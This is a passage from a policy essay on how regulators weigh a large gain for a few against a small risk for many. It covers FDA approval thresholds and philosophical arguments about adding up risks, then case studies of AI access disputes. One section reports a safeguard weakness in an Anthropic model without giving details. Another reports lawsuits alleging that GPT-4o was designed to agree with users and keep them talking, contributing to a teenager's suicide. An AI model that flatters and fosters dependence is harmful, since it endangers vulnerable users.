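The FDA encourages hearing speakers to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require it. It could require them to name any payment from the drug's maker or a competitor, with the amount and purpose, and check the answers against tax filings. A list of donors without amounts does not distinguish a $500 gift from half the budget, and only 5 per cent of McCoy's 104 groups published exact figures. Voluntary disclosure works poorly. A review cited in *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* found that 73 per cent of funded groups did not mention the funding on their websites, and *Information About Canadian Patient Groups’ Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (Lexchin, 2025) found the available records in Canada incomplete and inconsistent. France makes the companies report their payments, which spares small charities the paperwork.

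Committee members already have to tell the FDA about such ties, but the relevant part takes up about 2 per cent of the form and does not require details. Kanter and Mankowitz recommend a clearer form and want the FDA to publish the waivers that let members with these ties take part, which it has never done.

A regulator has to survey the whole affected group to learn the views of patients who never came to the hearing, because disclosure does not provide them. A company knows everyone who joined its trial, including those who dropped out, and the FDA could have an independent body ask all of them whether they would take the drug again. It could also survey people with the disease who have never taken the drug. A random sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. For eteplirsen, with fewer than 2,000 eligible Americans, the agency could have tried to reach every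 family. The FDA already has some experience with this kind of evidence, since its reviewers referred to data on patients' experiences in almost two-thirds of 800 reviews, according to The Evidence Base's *FDA report examines patient experience data in drug development and regulatory review*. But a record of symptoms does not show how much risk patients would accept to relieve them.

A city could do the same before voting on robotaxis. It would need to question blind people and wheelchair users separately and include people who don't belong to any organisation.

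Regulators can also look for members of advocacy groups who disagree with their group's position. In 1994 the FDA heard both sides of the saquinavir argument because people with AIDS had split in public, and the conditions TAG proposed were more useful than a united demand for speed would have been. Most disagreements never become so visible. An agency could ask each organisation how it consulted its members and what the minority wanted, and let dissenters testify by video or in writing.

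The FDA could also pay for travel, so that the company no longer decides who can afford to come. Patients and relatives gave about 710 of the testimonies that Rand's team counted over nine years. If each trip cost $1,500, the FDA could have paid for all of them for roughly $120,000 a year, compared with the $7.32 billion budget it requested for 2027. It could reserve some of the funded places for people who stopped taking the drug. For Elevidys, it could have heard separately from parents whose sons could no longer walk.

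## How a regulator can weigh a large gain for a few against a small risk for many

Even if a regulator knew exactly what patients wanted, it would still have to weigh that against the risk to everyone else. The simplest way is to express the gain and the risk in the same unit and compare the totals. The product and numbers in the following example are invented.

Ten thousand people have an illness that halves the value of each year they live, and a new product would restore the missing half. It would give them 5,000 healthy life-years every year. The product also exposes 100 million other people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year. About 100 of them would die, each losing 40 years, which makes 4,000 life-years. Access wins narrowly, and small changes matter:

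| Case | Gain per year | Loss per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5,000 | 4,000 | +1,000 |
| Each user really gains 0.375 of a year | 3,750 | 4,000 | −250 |
| The same users, but a tenth of the exposure | 5,000 | 400 | +4,600 |

The benefit and the harm are equal if the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.4 of a year, or if the risk rises from 1 to 1.25 in a million. Few studies measure a benefit or a rare risk that precisely. But if the regulator can cut exposure to a tenth without turning away any users, the benefit outweighs the harm even at twelve times the estimated risk. In a close case, limiting exposure can help more than refining the estimates.

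The product may also turn out to be useless, and outsiders would then face the same risk for nothing. The regulator should allow it only if the chance that it works, multiplied by the gain of 5,000, exceeds the harm of 4,000, which requires more than 80 per cent confidence. With a tenth of the exposure, the harm falls to 400 and the threshold to 8 per cent. *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* gives the same rule for medical research, where people need less certainty to accept a finding when the ratio of benefit to harm is higher.

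### How sure to be that a drug works

Drug regulators mostly demand the same certainty for every disease. A trial produces a Z-score, which is the difference between the treated patients and the comparison group, divided by the typical size of a chance difference. A useless drug scores zero on average and exceeds 1.96 by luck in 2.5 per cent of trials. The FDA normally counts a score above 1.96 as a success. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out which threshold would do patients the least harm. For a disease with N patients and a trial with n patients in each group, they counted these losses:

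| | The drug is useless and has side effects | The drug works |
|---|---|---|
| During the trial | n × c₁ | n × γ × N × c₂ |
| If the FDA refuses it | 0 | N × c₂ |
| If the FDA approves it | N × c₁ | 0 |

Here c₁ is the harm a useless drug's side effects do to one patient, and c₂ is the harm to one patient of going without a drug that works. Each extra volunteer delays a good drug slightly for everyone, and γ measures that delay. The researchers set γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group does 4 per cent as much harm as refusing a good drug outright.

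The best threshold, λ, is the score at which approving and refusing the drug carry the same expected harm:

λ = D/2 − ln(R)/D, where R = (p₁ × c₂) ÷ (p₀ × c₁)

D is the average score of a working drug in a trial of that size, p₁ is the chance, before the trial, that the drug works, and p₀ is the chance that it does not. If R is 1, the two errors matter equally and the threshold lies halfway between zero and D. If wrongful refusal does more harm, R is above 1 and the threshold falls.

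Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated c₂ from American health statistics for 2010. They added a disease's deaths to the years patients lived with its disabilities, weighted by severity, and divided the sum by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gave a c₁ of 0.07, which they used for every drug. They assumed that half of the drugs in such trials work, then chose the trial size and the threshold together.

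| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of going without a working drug (c₂) | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| R | about 10 | about 0.7 |
| Patients in each group | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best threshold | 0.59 | 2.25 |
| Chance that a useless drug passes | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance that a working drug passes | 98.8% | 98.2% |

On these figures, the usual threshold of 2.5 per cent is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The figure can also be high for diseases other than cancer. The 2015 paper gives 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver, which had no effective treatment.

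Suppose companies run trials of this size on 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer, and 50 of the drugs work. With the usual threshold, the FDA would approve about 40 working drugs and one useless one. With the looser threshold, it would approve about 49 working drugs and 14 useless ones. If missing a working drug is ten times worse than taking a useless one, the nine extra working drugs easily outweigh the 13 extra useless ones. But more than one in five of the approved drugs would be useless, and doctors would not know which.

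### What the threshold depends on

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that half the drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60 per cent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best threshold would approve 51.2 per cent of the ineffective ones. The FDA would then approve even a drug that had done slightly worse than the placebo. If only 20 per cent worked, the same formulas give roughly 7 per cent. The record of accelerated approvals for cancer suggests caution about this assumption.

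The threshold can also change which drugs companies test. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $500 million. A company that knows its drug is useless would expect to earn $12.5 million from a 2.5 per cent chance of approval, so it would not run the trial. At 27.9 per cent it would expect about $140 million. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) raises the possibility that looser error control would change the mix of drugs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) models this directly, using estimates of trial costs, profits and companies' appetite for risk. If companies respond like this, a smaller share of the drugs in trials will work, and the best threshold will be stricter than the one that attracted the useless drugs.

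The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) says that a trial's criteria for success could be set to minimise the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or refusing an effective one. The criteria could also reflect how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. The draft is not binding and does not recommend particular thresholds.

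Someone also has to decide how bad each error is. According to *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design*, patients with a serious, fast-moving disease are likely to accept more uncertainty to get earlier access, while patients with a milder, chronic one are likely to prefer waiting. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board drawn from patient groups could estimate the harm from each error, and that the FDA should treat its estimates only as advice to prevent manipulation. A random survey of patients would avoid the groups' ties to drug companies.

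Their method leaves out the money spent on useless drugs and counts harm only to people with the disease, but a regulator can include outsiders by adding their losses. In the invented example, refusing a product that works loses a net 1,000 life-years and approving a useless one loses 4,000. At even odds, R is the first loss divided by the second, or 0.25, so the regulator should be stricter than for prostate cancer. With a tenth of the exposure, the losses are 4,600 and 400, so R rises to 11.5 and the regulator can be about as lenient as for pancreatic cancer.

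### The worst off and the unwilling

Adding up life-years counts each year equally, whoever gets it, but many people would give more weight to a year for someone very ill. Montazerhodjat and Lo cite a 2008 report on this question from the Citizens Council of NICE, the body that decides which treatments the English health service should pay for. In 2022 NICE began multiplying health gains by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions. In the example, a multiplier of 1.2 turns 3,750 life-years into 4,500, so access comes out better even with the smaller gain.

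It is less obvious who the worst off are. Before the release they are the patients, but afterwards they may be the 100 people who died. Each of those people lost 40 years, and a patient would have to use the product for 80 years to gain as much. A regulator that gives extra weight only to people who are already ill favours those it can identify over those it can't.

The 100 million outsiders have not agreed to the risk, and a regulator could reflect this by giving their losses extra weight. In the example, any weight above 1.25 reverses the decision. If a confined release cut their exposure to a tenth, the weight would have to be more than 12.5, so people who disagree about how much consent matters could still agree to that release.

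A regulator cannot ask 100 million people for permission, and if each of them had a veto, nobody could drive a car. It can instead ask whether outsiders would have had reason to agree in advance. Suppose the illness strikes one person in 10,000 at random. Someone who does not know whether she will get it would gain an average of 26 minutes of healthy life a year from the product and lose 21, so she has reason to accept it. Someone who knows she will never get the illness has no such reason, so the argument is stronger for cancer or blindness, which can happen to almost anyone, than for an inherited disease that appears in childhood.

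### Whether tiny risks add up

The example treats 100 million tiny risks as equal to 100 deaths, and some philosophers object to sums of this kind. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks it would be wrong to leave Jones there however many people are watching. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can object only on their own behalf, so the viewers' complaints cannot be added together.

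In the example, this favours access by a wide margin. A patient without access can complain of losing half a healthy year every year, while an outsider can complain only of a risk that shortens her life by an average of 21 minutes a year. Access would still be favoured if the product exposed a billion people to that risk and killed 1,000 of them a year, with a loss of 40,000 life-years, and few regulators could defend that result.

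Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. To stop a pathogen that would kill millions, a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California. In Florida, one known man, Bob Johnson, would lose a leg. In California, exactly one of 40 million people would die, but nobody knows which. It seems clear that the government should choose Florida. Yet Johnson can complain of a certain injury, while each Californian can complain only of a one-in-40-million risk of death, which is no worse than many risks people take every day.

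Contractualists have tried judging an act either by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them in the end. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues that judging by outcomes makes an act's wrongness depend on its consequences, while judging by prospects brings equally serious problems and works only in a few simplified cases. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that judging by prospects makes it matter morally whether anyone knows who the victim is, which should be irrelevant. He proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

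Steuwer's own answer depends on whether the victim's fate is already fixed. If the Californian who will die has a genetic weakness, she already faces certain death, even though nobody can identify her, so her complaint outweighs Johnson's. If a roulette wheel picks the victim at random, nobody faces more than a one-in-40-million risk, and Steuwer would allow the release over California. By this reasoning, a regulator should worry more about a drug that kills 100 carriers of a rare gene than about a machine that kills 100 people at random. The distinction would probably not matter to the victims' families, but it has a practical use, because doctors may be able to find the carriers with a test and keep them away from the drug.

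Refusing to add up harms across people also leads to odd results when every harm is severe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years less a day. Comparing people one at a time favours sparing the one. Contractualists can explain why numbers matter when harms are equal. If five swimmers are trapped on one rock and one on another, one of the five cancels out the lone swimmer, and the other four still have a claim to rescue. This reasoning doesn't work in Parfit's case because the harms are slightly unequal, and Parfit would let people appeal to the total harm instead.

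A regulator can accept Scanlon's verdict about Jones, refusing to let any number of trivial harms outweigh a grave one, and still add up deaths. The 100 outsiders in the example die, which is at least as serious as what the patients lose, and it makes little difference to them that the risk was small when the regulator imposed it. The regulator still has to decide which harms are too small to count, such as a few minutes' delay behind a stalled robotaxi.

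### Scattered deaths and disasters

Suppose the product kills nobody in most years, but each year has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people at once. The expected number of deaths is still 100 a year, and each outsider's risk is still one in a million. Steuwer compares the roulette wheel, which is certain to kill one Californian, with 40 million separate guns that each have a one-in-40-million chance of firing. The guns also kill one person on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 26 per cent chance that at least two people do. Someone who considers only expected deaths, or only each person's risk, has no reason to prefer either. The philosopher Victor Tadros, whom Steuwer discusses, thinks the difference matters.

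A regulator has good reasons to treat the possible disaster as worse. Hospitals that can treat 100 scattered casualties in a year cannot treat 100,000 in a day, so more of the injured die, and a large enough disaster can destroy the institutions that people need to recover. To allow for this, a regulator could raise the number of deaths in any one event to a power above 1. With a power of 1.2, a disaster that kills 100,000 people counts as a million deaths. The expected loss rises from 4,000 to 40,000 life-years a year, far more than the gain from access. If confining the product limited a disaster to 10,000 deaths, the expected loss would fall to about 2,500 life-years a year, and the gain from access would be larger. The power of 1.2 is only an illustration, and a regulator could not work out the right power from crash or trial data.

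Experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. Investigators may be able to trace the deaths from a product that kills 100 people every year, but a product with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of disaster has a 99 per cent chance of causing none in its first ten years. The regulator therefore has to rely on understanding how the product could fail, and can't wait for the statistics.

### What waiting is worth

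The calculations so far are for a regulator that decides once, but it can also wait and learn. Suppose that the users' gain is equally likely to be 0.625 or 0.375 of a year. Access produces a net 2,250 life-years a year at the larger gain and loses 250 at the smaller. A further study would show which gain is correct. The table gives the average result over ten years.

| Policy | Expected net life-years |
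|---|---|
| Release now and never withdraw | 10,000 |
| Refuse for one year of study, then release only if the gain is large | 10,125 |
| Refuse for three years of study, then release only if the gain is large | 7,875 |
| Release now, study for one year, withdraw if the gain is small | 11,125 |

A short wait is slightly better than an irreversible release, but a long wait is much worse. Releasing the product while studying it is best, but only if the release doesn't ruin the study and the regulator can withdraw the product in practice. Accelerated approval has often failed to meet one of these conditions.

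Waiting is worth far more when the product might cause severe harm. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 100 times as dangerous as it seems, the expected loss rises from 4,000 to 7,960 life-years a year, and the expected harm of immediate release exceeds the benefit. If a year of tests could show whether the product is that dangerous, the regulator would have a 99 per cent chance of being able to allow it afterwards.

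Kalra and Groves argue for releasing driverless cars early partly because engineers learn from the miles the cars drive, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled how long to wait before launching superintelligent AI. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), models both learning by doing, which comes from wider use of a technology, and learning by waiting, which comes from the passage of time. In their model, nobody can reverse a technology's spread. Wider use teaches people about its dangers but may commit them to a harmful product, while waiting delays the gains.

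In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it also gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may spread in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence arrives. The firm faces no tax or penalty below the cap. If it goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably seen something worrying, and because it is more willing to take risks than society is, society should prefer the slower pace too. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

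The proof assumes that the firm is too eager. But many drug companies refuse to supply dying patients, and a cap cannot make a reluctant company move faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They add that going slowly gives people time to develop safeguards as well as to learn.

A small risk to each person is hard to measure even after a product is released. About 900,000 of 100 million Americans die in an ordinary year, and that number varies by roughly 950 through chance alone, so 100 extra deaths would not show up in the total. The regulator needs a comparison group, or a kind of death distinctive enough to trace to the product. Even if it could trace every death, it would need about 78 million person-years of exposure to be reasonably sure that a true risk of one in a million was below the break-even of 1.25 in a million.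 Full release would provide that in less than ten months. A release a tenth of the size would expose fewer people while the risk was unknown, but would take about eight years.

### Comparing the instruments

A regulator has more choices than yes and no. The table compares five of them.

| Instrument | Exposure | Evidence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone the product can reach | Little, unless someone pays for a study | Weak once users depend on the product |
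| Conditional release | The same as full release | The maker must collect it, but may be slow | Good on paper, but users and the maker resist withdrawal |
| Vetted access | Limited to approved users and the people around them | Good records, but on untypical users | Good while the maker controls supply |
| Compensation | Falls only if the cost leads the maker to reduce it | Claims help if people can trace the harm | None for the dead |
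| Refusal | None, apart from trials | Only from trials and laboratory tests | The regulator can change its mind, but patients can't recover the lost time |

Conditional release suits a product whose main uncertainty is whether it works, because the people harmed if it fails are mostly those who chose to use it. It does little to protect bystanders, who face the full risk while the maker collects evidence.

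Vetted access works best when it cuts outsiders' exposure by a larger proportion than it cuts the benefit. In the example, keeping all 10,000 users but only a tenth of the exposure raises the net gain from 1,000 to 4,600 life-years. If the regulator can cut exposure only by turning away nine users in ten, the net gain falls to 100. Limiting a city to a tenth as many robotaxis is closer to the second case, because it reduces passenger trips and pedestrians' exposure by about the same proportion. Keeping the cars off the most dangerous roads is closer to the first. A limit that only shrinks the release can still be worthwhile as a precaution, because it reduces the loss if the risk turns out to be much worse than expected.

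Compensation deals with fairness more directly than with safety. If a life-year is worth $100,000, the outsiders in the example lose $400 million a year. A fee of $40,000 per user would cover that loss and still leave users better off, because each gains half a life-year, worth $50,000. Most patients could not pay the fee themselves, so it would fall on the maker or an insurer. The maker would then have a reason to make the product safer. But if nobody can tell which 100 deaths the product caused, the money can only go to everyone exposed, at $4 each. Few people would regard $4 as payment for a risk they never agreed to. A disaster might also bankrupt the maker, so the regulator would have to collect the money or require insurance beforehand.

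Refusal makes most sense when the possible harm is catastrophic and testing before release can reveal it. It is hard to justify when only use can settle the question, because the regulator will know no more in five years than it does today. A regulator that refuses should therefore say what evidence would change its mind and who will collect it.

Conditional release and vetted access both depend on somebody still being able to stop the product. A regulator can order a drug off pharmacy shelves or a fleet of taxis off the road, but it can't recall a recipe or a computer file that thousands of people have copied. For products like these, it has to finish weighing the gain against the risk before the maker releases the first copy.

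## Who has asked for access to AI models, and what happened

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. This lets them limit a model to chosen users, block some of its uses, or switch it off, which they could not do if people had copies. Since 2023 several groups have pressed the companies, or the governments that regulate them, to restore a model or lift a restriction. In medicine, the head of a health-care company has argued on patients' behalf against slowing AI down.

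| Who stood to gain | Request | Who bore the risk | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-security staff | Return of two Anthropic models | Anyone who relies on software that attackers could break into | US Commerce Department | Order lifted after 18 days |
| ChatGPT users attached to GPT-4o | Keep the old model | Mainly the users themselves | OpenAI | Restored within days, retired six months later |
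| Blind users of a photo-description app | Descriptions of faces | People in the photographs | OpenAI | Descriptions allowed, without names |
| Patients | No general slowdown of AI | Patients whom AI treats wrongly, and everyone else if the gravest warnings are right | Governments, hospitals and AI companies | Still in dispute, while Utah tries out AI prescribing |

### Computer-security defenders

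Most large programs contain mistakes that an intruder could use to break in, so a tool that finds them is as useful to attackers as to the people who repair the software. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding such mistakes and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead it gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and includes a promise of up to $100 million of free use.

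On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose them based on how many people depend on their software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Those people gain from the scheme without organising or even knowing about it. But they depend on Anthropic to pick the right partners, and a small hospital or a volunteer programmer outside the 200 partners could not use the model. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need tools like this.

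Within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By then, according to Anthropic, the slow part was checking the reports, telling the people responsible for the software and distributing fixes. Giving the model to people who can repair their own software would therefore do more good than giving it to more people who only search for flaws, which would add to the backlog. The partners also had limited time, because Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards.

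On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters that block security-related requests, including many harmless ones. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that nobody had yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough to give everyone Mythos's security abilities. Fable 5's filters avoided this problem by withholding most of those abilities from the public.

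Researchers at Amazon then reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The department did not publish the order. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that officials treated the use of a model over the internet as an export of technology. The department had taken the opposite view of online software in three earlier opinions, and a bill in Congress would give it the power it was now using. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal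 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

### The open letter and the reopening

Two days after the order, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. SC Media gives its title as *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. The letter had more than 40 signers that Sunday evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), roughly 100 on Monday (The Next Web, *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*) and nearly 150 on Tuesday (Axios, *Trump's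 Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They included security executives and researchers from large firms. Few patient groups have organised so fast, but the signers were professionals who had colleagues in common and whose daily work had just been interrupted.

The signers wrote that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders". They also wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at security work but "not uniquely good". These statements are in tension, because if other models are nearly as good, neither attackers nor defenders lost much when Fable 5 went offline.

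The letter makes more sense if the two models are considered separately. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Anyone can download Kimi, an open-weight model, so no American order could withdraw it. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore kept little from attackers. The order also withdrew Mythos 5, which was much harder for defenders to replace and whose users Anthropic had already vetted.

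Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its own tests, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who signed the letter and had read Amazon's findings, also concluded that the findings concerned defensive work. However, The Next Web reports that some of the signers had warned in April about the dangers of Mythos. The two positions are consistent if those signers trusted Anthropic's vetting, but they had changed which danger they emphasised.

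The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic disputed this and said the weakness was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model. Officials were also reportedly worried that people in China could get access to Mythos. An official who cannot yet tell how serious a weakness is has good reason to suspend a model for a few days, since a short pause does much less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. That argument gets weaker the longer officials have had to study the evidence, and outsiders could not judge it because the department did not disclose its reasons.

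Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its own new models, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. The government lifted the order on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. Glasswing partners outside the United States had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

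The letter may have helped, but Lutnick gave other reasons, mainly Anthropic's cooperation and its promise to work with the government on standards. Anthropic also had to change its product. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported weakness in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had warned that any repair would make the model less useful to defenders. The signers got the models back, but they did not persuade the government that there was nothing to repair. They had more success on who should get access first, since operators of critical infrastructure regained the stronger model before the public regained the weaker one.

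Anthropic also promised to let officials test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release. It proposed that the industry score each new weakness by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A shared score might have settled the June dispute sooner, because Amazon, Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about severity. Such a score would work only if someone other than the model's maker assigned it.

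Anthropic has kept the division between the two kinds of model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as computer security and the life sciences. Defenders are still asking for more help. OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, urges a worldwide effort to strengthen hospitals, water plants and other services while defenders still have an advantage.

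### Users attached to GPT-4o

Unlike the security professionals, who wanted a model for their work, many of the people who protested in August 2025 wanted one for company. On 6 and 7 August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands complained within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

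*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read all the posts and sorted them into ten overlapping categories. About 13 per cent of the posts described practical dependence, such as a business that relied on the model's style of writing. About 27 per cent described an emotional bond, and 6 per cent described both. Some users had named the model and thought of it as an individual who could not exist on any other system. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression.

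Lai also asked why private disappointment became a campaign about rights. She used lists of words to identify posts in which users complained of losing a choice, and posts in which they wrote about rights, consent or a voice in the company's decisions. This language of rights appeared in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15 per cent of those that did not. Among the 31 posts that used the strongest words, such as "forced", it appeared in 52 per cent. Posts expressing grief or betrayal showed no clear pattern of this kind. People seem to accept losing a favourite product more readily if they have a say in it, and OpenAI could easily have given them one by announcing the change in advance.

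That conclusion rests on few posts, and a person who is already angry may use both kinds of language without one leading to the other. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and more than half fitted none of the ten categories. Lai warns that the posts may not represent users who said nothing in public. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time, so the study can show what the campaigners felt but not how many people agreed with them.

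The posts also leave out anyone the model had harmed. In the same month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too quickly and designed it to agree with users and keep them talking. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death.

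Lawsuits and grateful posts can't show how common the harm or the benefit was. The lawsuits make the decision harder, though, because the families blame a quality close to the warmth that some users called a lifeline. A doctor can at least diagnose cancer before prescribing a drug for it, but OpenAI could not easily tell in advance which lonely users would feel better after months of conversation and which would get worse. An adult who knows the danger might reasonably accept it, but a 16-year-old cannot consent in the same way, and someone who depends on a chatbot may struggle to judge how it affects her.

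On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to adapt and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the models sounded. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits, so it is unclear whether they influenced the decision.

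The 0.1 per cent figure understates the remaining demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers and most people use ChatGPT free. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 per cent is several hundred thousand people. If one user in 20 pays, it is also 2 per cent of those who had the choice. Still, about 98 per cent of paying users would then have moved to other models within six months, which suggests that many of those who objected in August mainly needed time to adjust.

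OpenAI had begun to estimate which users were under 18, so it could have kept GPT-4o for adults who asked for it, with a warning and a limit on long sessions. But it would have had to keep maintaining an old model for a small group, and some of those adults might also have been vulnerable. Even after the withdrawal, OpenAI left GPT-4o available to software developers for the time being, so a determined user with some technical skill could still reach it. No regulator took part in any of these decisions.

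### Blind people and descriptions of faces

Blind people who use the app Be My Eyes can photograph something and hear a description of it. The app began by connecting them with sighted volunteers. In March 2023 it started testing a version based on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The test grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision people to 16,000 by September, when they were requesting a total of about 25,000 descriptions a day.

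During the test OpenAI stopped the model from describing people. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reports that OpenAI blurred their faces and that the model still described the rest of the scene. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called the result "frustrating and disappointing" for its users, who could not check their own appearance, follow what friends posted on social media, or find out what was in a family photograph. Be My Eyes wanted basic descriptions of faces and accepted that identifying people by name raised legal questions that would take longer to settle.

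A week later OpenAI accepted the distinction in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks. The report notes that testers wanted to know what a sighted person can learn "simply by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror". OpenAI was therefore working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe people's features without naming them. It also wrote that it hoped to let blind people identify others one day if it could address the privacy and bias risks, without giving a date. For the general public, it had trained the model to refuse more than 98 per cent of requests to identify a person, and most requests to judge traits such as race.

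The risk here falls on the people in the photographs. A stranger on a train has not agreed to have her face described, but she can hardly object to a blind passenger learning what everyone else in the carriage can see. Her objection is much stronger if the app gives her name, which sighted passengers could not learn by looking at her. The argument from equality fully supports describing people but only partly supports identifying them. Sighted people recognise their friends across a room, and blind people could do the same if the app recognised only people who had agreed to it and supplied a photograph. Strangers would remain anonymous. OpenAI's blanket refusal protected strangers, but it also prevented a blind woman from finding her husband in a crowd.

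OpenAI's limit on description no longer applies. Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, has written for the BBC about using Be My Eyes as a mirror, such as when she applies skin-care products. The blind people she interviewed often found the experience "both empowering and disorienting at once". An app that comments on someone's appearance has to apply a standard of beauty, and a user who can't see her face can't easily disagree. Names are a separate matter, and Be My Eyes had not asked for them in 2023.

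The new ability also put users at risk. One tester said that the app had "very confidently" described an item that was not on the menu, and early testers worried about such basic errors. Be My Eyes tells people not to use it to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street, and lets them switch to a human volunteer. These measures suit blind users well because they keep the app available and warn against uses where a mistake would be dangerous.

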